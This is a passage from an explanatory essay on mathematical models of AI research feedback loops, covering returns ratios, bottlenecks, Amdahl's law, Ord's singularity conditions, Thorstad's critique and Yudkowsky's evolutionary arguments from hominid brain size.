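In these models, growth could stay steady while research forces expanded because the extra researchers made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A country that doubles the share of its people in research grows faster for a while and ends up with technology 2^(λ/β) times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate returns to λn/β. Since the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%, n must eventually be the growth rate of the population. If the research force shrinks by a constant percentage each year, its total future research is finite,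 and technology levels off.

Exponential growth in Jones's model requires exponential population growth, so one could object that he has only moved the delicate assumption. Jones replies that population has a physical reason to grow this way, because cells and people reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas nothing comparable makes ideas multiply that way. He takes population growth as given, although Michael Kremer's 1993 model had made it depend on technology, so that population and technology each affected the other's growth.

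AI systems could close it in another way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes recent models in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing. If C is that computing and A is the efficiency with which AI systems use it, the number of artificial researchers is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. Better software now raises the number of researchers, with strength λ, while fishing-out pulls the other way with strength β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that λ/β is above 1.

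This ratio is the returns ratio r. In the case of a steadily growing research force, cumulative effort also grows at the rate n, while technology grows at λn/β, so technology doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. Because λ = rβ, the exponent can also be written as

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

Since β is positive, p exceeds 1 exactly when r does. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, λ is 1 and β is 1/r, which gives the earlier formula p = 2 − 1/r.

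Estimating r from the output of a team of constant size would give too high a value, though. If such a team doubles its cumulative effort by working longer, technology eventually doubles 1/β times. That figure leaves out the loss that would occur as artificial researchers multiplied and got in one another's way. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.9, the fixed team's record gives 1.11, which suggests acceleration, but r is 0.83 and the closed loop has p = 0.85, so its percentage growth slows.

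### A research force made of papers

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the same threshold with a toy example. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers finish in three months. The third takes eighteen, which four researchers finish in four and a half months. Research output keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

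If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers and a month and a half. The doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and all of them together take eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for a doubling grows by more or less than the number of researchers, which doubles each time. The returns ratio r is 0.63 when the papers triple and 1.71 when they increase by half.

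A loop with r below 1 can still produce rapid improvement. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling of software takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The first five doublings, about a thirtyfold improvement, would take less than ten months.

### Two worked examples

The next table covers all three sources of researchers for λ = 0.75 and two values of β. In every row, technology starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year. The growing research force expands at 4% a year.

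| β | Researchers | Eventual growth | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | fixed | as t^(2/3) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | growing | 2% a year | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 1.5 | L = CA | as t^(4/3) | 2.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | fixed | as t² | 2.3 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | growing | 6% a year | 2.5 | 5.6 | 23.7 |
| 0.5 | L = CA | hyperbolic | 3.2 | 16.0 | infinite |

With β = 1.5, r is 0.5 and the closed loop has p = 0.25. Technology gains more points every year, but its percentage growth falls from 10% to 2.5% by year 40. The technology produced by the growing research force overtakes it in year 76 and stays ahead. Replacing an ever-larger human research force with such a loop, running on a fixed amount of computing, would speed up progress for decades and slow it afterwards.

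With β = 0.5, r is 1.5 and p is 1.25. Each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before. In the equation, capability reaches 256 after thirty years and becomes infinite after forty.

Feedback also matters below the threshold if computing keeps growing. Suppose that C grows at a rate m. If only additional chips increased the number of AI researchers, efficiency would grow at λm/β, which is half of m when β is 1.5. If gains in efficiency also add researchers, efficiency grows at λm/(β − λ), which equals m. In this example, feedback doubles the growth rate but doesn't make it accelerate. In general, feedback multiplies the rate by 1/(1 − r), so the effect is larger when r is closer to 1.

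Complete automation may not be necessary either. Jones divides research into tasks and lets machines do a share α of them. His model has no stepping-on-toes effect, and its machines accumulate as the economy grows. If extra work on one task can make up for less work on another, technology grows at n/(β − α), and growth explodes once α reaches β, which is two-thirds of the tasks if β = 2/3. Jones finds this result hard to reconcile with the past. Computers, lasers and DNA sequencers have been taking over research tasks for a century without any rise in American growth, although he allows that growth might have slowed without them.

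### Experiments and the people who run them

AI research also needs computing for experiments, and a fixed stock of chips may limit how many researchers can usefully work. Let E be that computing, and let R be the research input that L and E produce together, which replaces L in Jones's equation. The effect of adding researchers then depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing can replace each other.

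The following table shows how much R rises when labour increases and experimental computing stays the same, if the two matter equally and both start at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 16.6 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30.3 | 266 | none |

If σ is above 1, labour can eventually replace experiments. Total research then grows in proportion to L, and the exponent is again 1 + λ − β.

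At σ = 1 the inputs combine as R = L^a E^(1−a), where a is the weight on labour, and the exponent becomes p = 1 + aλ − β. In the explosive example, with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, growth stays hyperbolic only if a exceeds two-thirds. Raising a from 0.5, the value in the table, to 0.8 raises p from 0.875 to 1.1. At the table's value, growth is therefore not hyperbolic, even though no limit stops research from growing.

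When σ is below 1, experiments limit how large R can get. With σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of free researchers would at most double R, which would make progress about 1.7 times as fast when λ is 0.75. After that, technology would grow as if the research force were fixed, along the t² curve instead of the hyperbola. With σ = 0.9, the limit is so high that a thousandfold rise in labour leaves R far below it, so a loop could go through many doublings before anyone could tell that σ was slightly below 1.

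### Which links are essential

In 2017, Aghion and his co-authors gave the general argument for a low σ. They treat research as a large number of tasks and assume that σ is below 1, so that progress depends most on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". A single round of automation then raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, because the remaining human tasks limit progress. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth rises as though the number of researchers were growing. Complete automation can still lead to an infinity if fishing-out is weak enough.

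Aghion and colleagues set σ below 1 partly because a value above 1 would imply that researchers are unnecessary and that the ordinary accumulation of machines would make growth explode without any AI. They also point to computing, whose speed had risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War while economic growth had not accelerated. This is good evidence that fast arithmetic cannot replace everything else in an economy, but weaker evidence about software research, where computing and thinking make up much more of the work.

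Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper, work out what such "weak links" would cost. If tasks that account for a share s of spending suddenly became infinitely productive, total output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The upper limits in the previous table follow from this formula with s = 1/2. For the American economy, the formula implies that infinitely productive machines that did cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise output by 50% if σ were 0.5, and by less than a fifth if σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

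Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which ideas and goods are both increasingly automated. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth can accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Jones and Tonetti cite Benjamin Jones (2025) for the point that bottlenecks could restrain growth even when AI automates research. They also cite Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) among the papers that raise the possibility of explosive growth.

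Computing might not be a bottleneck even if σ is low. Eth and Davidson observe that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the number of experiments rises in proportion to A, both inputs grow together, R grows with them, and p is 1 + λ − β for any σ. This argument holds as long as an experiment of a given kind stays useful. If researchers can learn only from experiments that use as much computing as the latest systems, better software does not let them run more experiments.

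Eth and Davidson think that small experiments can often stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They add that abundant artificial researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before an experiment ran and stop it as soon as the result was clear. But they also say that fixed computing power might make β larger. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers try methods that had been impractical, and they may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale. With no new scales to explore, the easy ideas would run out faster. Eth and Davidson roughly halved their best guess for r to allow for fixed computing power.

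*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement over AI and growth largely to different views of how serious these bottlenecks are. The question is narrower for software research than for the whole economy because it concerns one main bottleneck. The two sides can accept the same equation and still disagree about σ and about how much computing a useful experiment needs.

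A loop that includes chips could remove the bottleneck. Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers AI systems that also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. The returns ratios of the separate loops then add up, because the number of artificial researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing. Progress accelerates if the sum is above 1. For example, if doubling cumulative research produces 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance, it produces 1.2 doublings of the number of researchers, so the two improvements together could sustain acceleration even though neither could alone.

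## Why feedback loops level off

A loop with a returns ratio above 1 accelerates only while the ratio stays there. Bacteria in a flask double at regular intervals until food runs short, then multiply more slowly and eventually stop. The simplest equation for this pattern starts from proportional-rate progress but lets the percentage growth rate fall in a straight line, from k when capability is near zero to nothing when it reaches a ceiling K:

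dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

This is *logistic growth*, and its graph is an S-curve. At 1% of the ceiling, capability's proportional growth rate is 0.99k, 1% below the exponential rate k. At half the ceiling, it is 0.5k.

To solve the equation, divide the capability already reached by the capability still to come. This ratio, A/(K − A), grows exponentially at the rate k from beginning to end. Starting from A₀, capability is therefore

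A = K/(1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt))

The next table uses k = 0.1 and a starting level of 1.

| Years | K = 100 | K = 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 60 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 957 | 22,026 |

One ceiling is ten times as high as the other, but after ten years the two curves differ by only 1.5%, which a small measurement error would hide.

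In this model, the ceiling equals present capability divided by the proportional fall in the growth rate. If the growth rate has fallen by 2%, the ceiling is 50 times the present level. But if that measurement could be off by two percentage points either way, the ceiling could be as low as 25 times the present level, or there could be no ceiling. The estimate becomes precise only when capability is already halfway to the ceiling, where the growth rate has fallen by 50% and the same error puts the ceiling between 1.9 and 2.1 times the present level.

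Accelerating growth may not last, as world population shows. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a famous 1960 model in which population would become infinite by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Forecasters can also conclude too early that growth is leveling off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports an argument by Theodore Modis, who in 2002 fitted a logistic curve to the growth of complexity in the universe and concluded that the rate should have peaked around 1990. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so his fit implies that half of all the complexity there will ever be existed by then. Modis had at most a dozen years of data from after the supposed peak.

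The factor (1 − A/K) can also limit faster kinds of growth. The hyperbola with p = 2 and k = 0.1 would reach infinity after ten years. If its growth is multiplied by this factor, with K = 1,000, capability reaches 1% of the ceiling after 9.0 years, half of it after 10.05 and 99% after 10.1. Logistic growth takes 23, 69 and 115 years to reach the same levels. On the hyperbolic path, capability rises from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it in about five weeks, so an observer would have little time to notice the slowdown. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes that a hyperbola may stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

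### Ceilings and harder problems

A feedback loop may slow down because capability has a ceiling, improvements get steadily harder, one step in the process doesn't speed up, or each cycle takes a minimum time.

Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could lose a game that was too unbalanced. The solar system has only one star to supply energy, out of 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow. Even the best silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, as may the best neural networks of the best use of the same computing power. Training data lack information about many subjects. Flaws in the AI system that started the process might also stall progress before it reaches any of these limits. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well below perfect rationality, and two explosions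 could end at different levels.

With p = 1/2, the fishing-out effect sets no ceiling on capability, but each doubling lowers the percentage growth rate by 29%, starting with the first. Under logistic growth, going from 1% to 2% of the ceiling lowers the rate by only 1%, and going from 25% to 50% lowers it by a third. A long record can help distinguish these cases, because harder problems slow growth from the start, while a ceiling has little effect until capability gets close to it.

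### The step that does not speed up

Suppose a research project takes ten months. Eight months go on programming and analysis, which AI can speed up, and two on a training run, which it cannot. Even if the eight months of work become instantaneous, the project still takes two months, so the whole goes at most five times faster. This is *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share s of the original time goes m times faster, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

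1/((1 − s) + s/m)

| Share of time sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI makes the eight months of work ten times faster, the training run's share of the project's time grows from 20% to 71%, leaving much less to gain from further speed-ups. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula gives the same limits as the last column when σ is 0.5.

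Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the component processes can be sped up, and concludes that the whole can run at most ten times faster. The limit is tenfold only if those processes take nine-tenths of the running time. If one of ten components can't be sped up and it takes half of the time, the algorithm can run at most twice as fast, even if the other nine become instantaneous.

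Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same work. Better software might shorten the training run, or better researchers might learn more from each run. But if the slow step takes as long as before and the gain from each project is the same, the law limits progress to a multiple of its old pace. A field that used to improve by 10% a year and now moves five times faster improves by 61% a year, which is still exponential growth.

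### The time each cycle takes

A stage of a feedback loop that cannot speed up sets a minimum for the *generation time*, Ord's term for how long one trip round the loop takes. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the generation time is about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap. The volume rises in steps, which are usually too short to hear. In AI research, the steps may last months or years.

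The growth equations assume that every gain, however small, starts contributing to the next one without delay. Suppose instead that each cycle takes a year and adds A² to capability. Capability that starts at 1 then grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five years. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², it would reach infinity after one year. With yearly cycles, capability stays finite at every date, because only finitely many cycles come before that date and each adds a finite amount. This is still true if each cycle adds more, or if cycles get shorter but can't fall below some minimum length.

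Capability can double quickly even when each cycle is long. In the fifth year of this example, capability rises by a factor of 1,807, equivalent to doubling every 34 days, but each cycle still takes a year.

Ord calls growth *singular* if it reaches infinity at a finite date. His theorem says that a loop of this kind has singular growth if it meets two conditions, and otherwise does not:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet it because they total two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year do not, because their sum eventually exceeds any number.
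- Capability grows without bound as the cycles continue. The gains can even get smaller, as long as their sum has no limit.

Doing extremely well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other, as one of Ord's examples shows. The nth cycle takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. If capability starts at 1, it reaches a 620-digit number after about two years and a month, but it never becomes infinite. In another of his examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability rises by about 10 points in the first ten years and 69 in the first fifty, then becomes infinite shortly after year 100. Knowing whether growth is singular is therefore little help in judging how fast it is over any period that matters to people.

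Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. In continuous equations, this happens only in a narrow range of cases, such as Moravec's double exponential. When cycles have a minimum length, it happens whenever the gain per cycle grows more than proportionally with capability. Ord imagines capability growing by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year but remain finite at every date.

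Solomonoff's researchers and Yudkowsky's chip engineers meet the Zeno condition, because each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next. Ord doubts that real cycles can shrink towards zero. He estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and months to improve the main training stage of an AI model. An AI agent can revise its *scaffold* (the software through which it works) in seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same.

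If generation time settles at a minimum and each cycle adds the same number of points, the result is eventually constant-rate progress. If each cycle adds the same percentage, the result is an exponential. Ord finds the exponential quite plausible and describes four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at their own pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and cycles get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
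3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each cycle adds 10% to capability. The first cycle takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Capability at first grows by 10% a year. After a little over nine years, the cycles reach their minimum length. Capability has by then risen about tenfold, and it now triples every year. At the end of year ten it is 23 times the starting level, whereas it would have become infinite if cycles could keep getting shorter. If there is a ceiling at a million times the starting level, capability gets close to it roughly nine years later.

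No finite record can prove that a loop meets either of Ord's conditions, because both concern the loop's entire future. A loop can make up for a slow period later, or stop growing after a fast one. Ord treats a measured feedback exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

He also warns that progress can be dangerous without reaching a singularity, or even without being faster than exponential. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. Safety researchers, companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup would require speeding up at least 90% of the work, measured by the time it takes now.

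### Stall or blow up

Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that gradual progress was very unlikely. He wrote that a complicated chain of improvements that feeds back into itself should "either flatline or blow up". He thought it would progress gradually only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. His examples of flatlining were the optimising compiler and EURISKO, a program that improved some of its own rules and then stalled.

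His argument for the other outcome was historical. Constant pressure from natural selection had produced better brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. People whose brains stayed the same had then produced technology at an exponential pace or faster. He could not see how combining those two processes would produce progress at a human pace. He allowed for small loopholes, such as the possibility that intelligent redesign of minds might meet diminishing returns that blind evolution had not. He also doubted that anyone could write equations that accurately described a self-improving AI.

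In the comments, Goetz called this the most important and controversial claim in the argument. He thought it convincing only if no part of the process counteracted improvement as capability rose, which he considered unlikely.

The basic growth equation does not support a sharp division. The table below gives the time for a thousandfold rise, starting from A = 1 with k = 0.1.

| Feedback exponent | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
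|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 612 | 149 | 100 | 69 | 50 | 37 | 19 |

The percentage growth rate of a loop with p = 0.9 keeps falling, while a loop with p = 1.1 reaches infinity in a finite time. Over a thousandfold rise, though, the first takes only twice as long as the second. The pace also depends on k, and multiplying k by ten divides every figure in the table by ten.

Yudkowsky was describing a chain with several levels, and a chain magnifies small differences in how much each stage improves the next. In a loop with three stages, if a 1% gain at each stage improves the next by 0.8%, an initial 1% gain comes back as 0.51%. If it improves the next by 1.2%, the initial gain comes back as 1.73%. More stages make a result close to 1% less likely, unless something pushes the loop back towards it.

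Goetz's negative feedback could make growth exponential without requiring exactly the right diminishing returns. If a slow step prevents capability from growing by more than 60% a year, many loops that would otherwise explode settle at that rate, whatever their exponents.

Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example of negative feedback other than diminishing returns. He suggested that governments and bureaucracies hold back human economies, but thought an AI system would not have such problems and could remove any it did have. Goetz answered that systems grow until they are as complex as they can manage, so greater ability brings more complicated problems. He compared Yudkowsky to a tribesman who expects good government to solve everything. A physical process that takes a fixed time seems a better example than bureaucracy or complexity, because greater intelligence does not necessarily eliminate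 it.

Goetz also wanted to see equations with specific numbers before he would accept that an explosion was almost inevitable. Another reader pointed to mathematical limits, such as Claude Shannon's proof that a communication channel can carry only so much information without error. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be limits, but said he would still count his prediction as confirmed if they lay far above the familiar world. A process can therefore "blow up" in his sense and still level off. How far the ceiling lies above the starting point and how quickly the process reaches it matter in practice.

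### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad uses such limits to argue against the *singularity hypothesis*, which he defines as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. In his view, such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, which its defenders have not provided, though he does not say it is impossible. He gives four further reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, resources and physical laws set limits, and intelligence rises more slowly than computing power.

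His physical examples come from chipmaking. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them causes heat problems, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling by Neil Thompson and colleagues. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. He thinks few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

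A linear rise in chess ratings is weaker evidence that feedback loops level off than it seems, because it corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A loop also doesn't require intelligence to grow in proportion to computing power, because extra computing power can also run more artificial researchers.

Thorstad begins his bottleneck argument by saying that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says that one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His own example, in which the whole process can go ten times faster, supports the weaker claim. A tenfold limit rules out infinite speed, but it still allows the decade of progress each year that worries Ord.

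Thorstad has also written that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling will steadily slow, even when AI systems do all the research. A critic replied that research effort may grow faster than the difficulty, as in the faster version of Eth and Davidson's example about research papers, but noted that Thorstad's paper avoids this mistake.

Thorstad's criticism of particular arguments for an explosion is stronger. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by noting that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing much. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show whether the gains would continue over many rounds. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries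 may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

Bostrom's model reaches infinity in eighteen months because it assumes that recalcitrance, which he defines as the effort needed for each unit of improvement, halves whenever intelligence doubles. He derived this by supposing that AI systems had doubled in capability every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad disputes both suppositions. He replies that hardware is not intelligence, and that the research effort needed to double the capacity of chips had risen about eighteenfold. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising. But that figure is for the effort per doubling, and transistor counts rose far more than eighteenfold, so the effort per added transistor fell steeply. Thorstad's reply therefore depends mainly on his claim that intelligence did not rise in step with hardware. He accepts that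 larger datasets or faster hardware could bring real improvements, but sees no reason to expect these to last long enough for an explosion. He thinks Bostrom's suggestion that one missing insight could produce superintelligence just restates the explosion hypothesis.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments behind it and is less vulnerable to the objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but argues it is credible that self-improvement could soon change AI systems in ways that matter for safety. Neither conclusion requires infinite growth, so both are compatible with much of what Thorstad says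 about limits.

Davidson and his co-author assume that the number of artificial researchers rises in proportion to effective computing, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. An online commenter objected that adding identical copies of an AI system is not like hiring different people, and that running five copies of ChatGPT would not make its research ideas five times as good. The co-author replied that copies of an imaginary researcher called Ava could work on different tasks and learn different things, whereas a company that hires more and more engineers has to accept less talented ones. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would help almost in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots.

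Much of this disagreement is about λ in Jones's equation. If copies repeat one another's mistakes as well as their work, λ falls, and the returns ratio falls in proportion. Data on human researchers cannot establish the value of λ for copies, because no laboratory has ever employed many identical people.

### One S-curve after another

Engineers often replace a method that has reached its limit with a new one that can go further. Progress then consists of a series of S-curves, and the long-run trend depends on how much each new method adds and how long people wait for the next.

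Suppose every method raises capability tenfold and then stalls. If a new method arrives every ten years, long-run growth is exponential, at tenfold per decade. If the waits double from ten years to twenty and then forty, capability grows roughly as t^3.3, which is slower than any exponential. If the waits instead halve each time, starting from ten years, infinitely many methods arrive within twenty years and capability becomes infinite in that time. If methods arrive at regular intervals but each adds a fixed number of points instead of multiplying capability, the trend is a straight line.

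A succession of S-curves can therefore carry growth past the limits of any one method. A new kind of chip could get past the limits of silicon, and a new kind of learning system could get past those of neural networks. But new methods cannot remove a limit that applies to all of them, such as the energy available or the minimum time needed to build a factory or run an essential experiment.

A series of S-curves does not prove that there is a feedback loop, because people might find each new method through a constant level of effort. Where a loop does exist, faster researchers could shorten the wait for the next method if most of that time is spent thinking, but they would help less if most of it is spent on construction.

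A smooth historical trend can also make the arrival of successor technologies look more reliable than it is, because people tend to draw such trends for technologies that kept improving. Airliners got faster from one generation to the next until the jets of the 1960s, and apart from Concorde they have not got faster since. Anyone extrapolating in 1960 would have had to predict whether another method was coming, and could not have done so from the earlier S-curves.

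*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts that AI will advance in this stop-start way, with rapid progress resuming "for a while" once researchers find ways to add capabilities such as memory and iterative exploration, which may mean moving beyond large language models. It also argues that every recursive process in the Earth's history must have reached a limit, since the planet still exists in its current form. This is some evidence that limits exist, but weak evidence that they are low. If an earlier process had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to observe it, and photosynthesising microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen despite the limits on their own growth.

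## Evidence from evolution

The equations can't settle whether better minds are much harder to build than worse ones. Yudkowsky's main evidence that they aren't is the evolution of the human brain. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives the fullest version of the argument. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection kept improving hominid brains by the same method, without needing ever more time for each improvement. If difficulty rose no faster for a mind that used its improvements to improve itself further, that mind should improve faster and faster.

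By his dates, 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, a small-brained hominid that walked upright, and *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had needed ten times as much selection as the first, it would have taken 32 million years at the same pressure. He admits that this comparison depends on which fossils have names, since nobody has shown that the two steps were equal improvements. He relies instead on the overall record of brain sizes, throats suited to speech, tools and campfires, which seems to him to show linear progress or a little better.

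Yudkowsky also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. That energy could otherwise go to the immune system, for example. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, brains would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that better organisation made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

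His third argument is that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, other species should have had time to catch up with the leader. Many species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of all the others, but only one has language and science. The argument is weaker than it looks, because hominids had close rivals until recently. In data compiled for *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019), Neanderthal skulls average 1,426 millilitres in capacity and fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls 1,478. The rivals may be missing today because they died out, rather than because they never caught up.

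### How a mutation spreads

The fourth argument uses two formulas from population genetics. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers an advantage s, meaning that they leave 1 + s times as many offspring as the average member of a population of N individuals. Then

chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2s

time to spread, if it does ≈ 2 ln(N)/s generations

In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3% advantage arises in a population of 500,000. It has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, which would take 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Most helpful mutations disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry them. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance of spreading falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations.

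Yudkowsky concludes that improvements to hominid brains can't have kept getting smaller, because evolution would then have almost stopped. But the formulas set a minimum for gains in fitness, while his conclusion requires a minimum for gains in intelligence. He recognizes this problem for sexual selection, where a very small lead in cleverness may bring a large reproductive advantage, but it applies more widely. If hominids came to compete more with their brains and less with their teeth, a smaller improvement in thinking could have brought the same 3% advantage.

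The formulas also leave out how often helpful mutations arise. At a 3% advantage, about one in seventeen succeeds. If a more refined brain can be improved in fewer ways, successful mutations arise less often, although each still takes 875 generations to spread.

Independent mutations can spread at the same time, but a mutation that helps only when another is already common has to spread after it. About 80 such mutations could have spread one after another in the 72,000 generations between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky uses this limit to explain why the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, even if selection on it was intense. Complicated new machinery requires long chains of dependent mutations, and there hasn't been time for many such chains.

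### What the skulls show

Fossil skulls preserve the volume of the brains they held. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls covering 3.19 million years. A straight line fitted to the natural logarithms of their volumes against time rises by 0.416 per million years. That is exponential growth of 52% per million years, or a doubling about every 1.7 million years.

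The next table also uses the skulls to check Yudkowsky's intervals. It gives *Australopithecus afarensis* a volume of 458 ml and *Homo erectus* 969 ml, the averages that Miller and colleagues used. The second row starts 3.2 million years ago, with the oldest skulls in Gingerich's series, instead of five million years ago as Yudkowsky's dates imply. The last row ends with 906 people measured in the nineteenth century, whose volumes averaged 1,244 ml.

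| Step | Million years | Gain in ml | Ml per million years | Growth per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* to *erectus*, Yudkowsky's dates | 3.2 | 511 | 160 | 26% |
| The same, from the oldest skulls in the series | 1.4 | 511 | 365 | 71% |
| *Erectus* to fossil *sapiens* | 1.8 | 509 | 283 | 26% |
| *Erectus* to nineteenth-century *sapiens* | 1.8 | 275 | 153 | 15% |

With Yudkowsky's dates and the fossil humans, the two steps are almost equal in millilitres and the second is faster, so growth looks exponential. With the nineteenth-century measurements, it looks linear. With the later starting date, growth slows whichever endpoint is used. A species average also hides any change within the species, which matters for *Homo erectus* because it lasted a very long time. Three named fossils therefore can't establish the shape of the curve. But none of these choices gives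 a slowdown close to the tenfold one that Yudkowsky set out to rule out.

Using all the skulls doesn't quite settle the matter either. When Gingerich grouped them into periods of 100,000 years, he found four phases:

- little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago
- growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million
- little change from 1.5 to 0.7 million
- growth from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago

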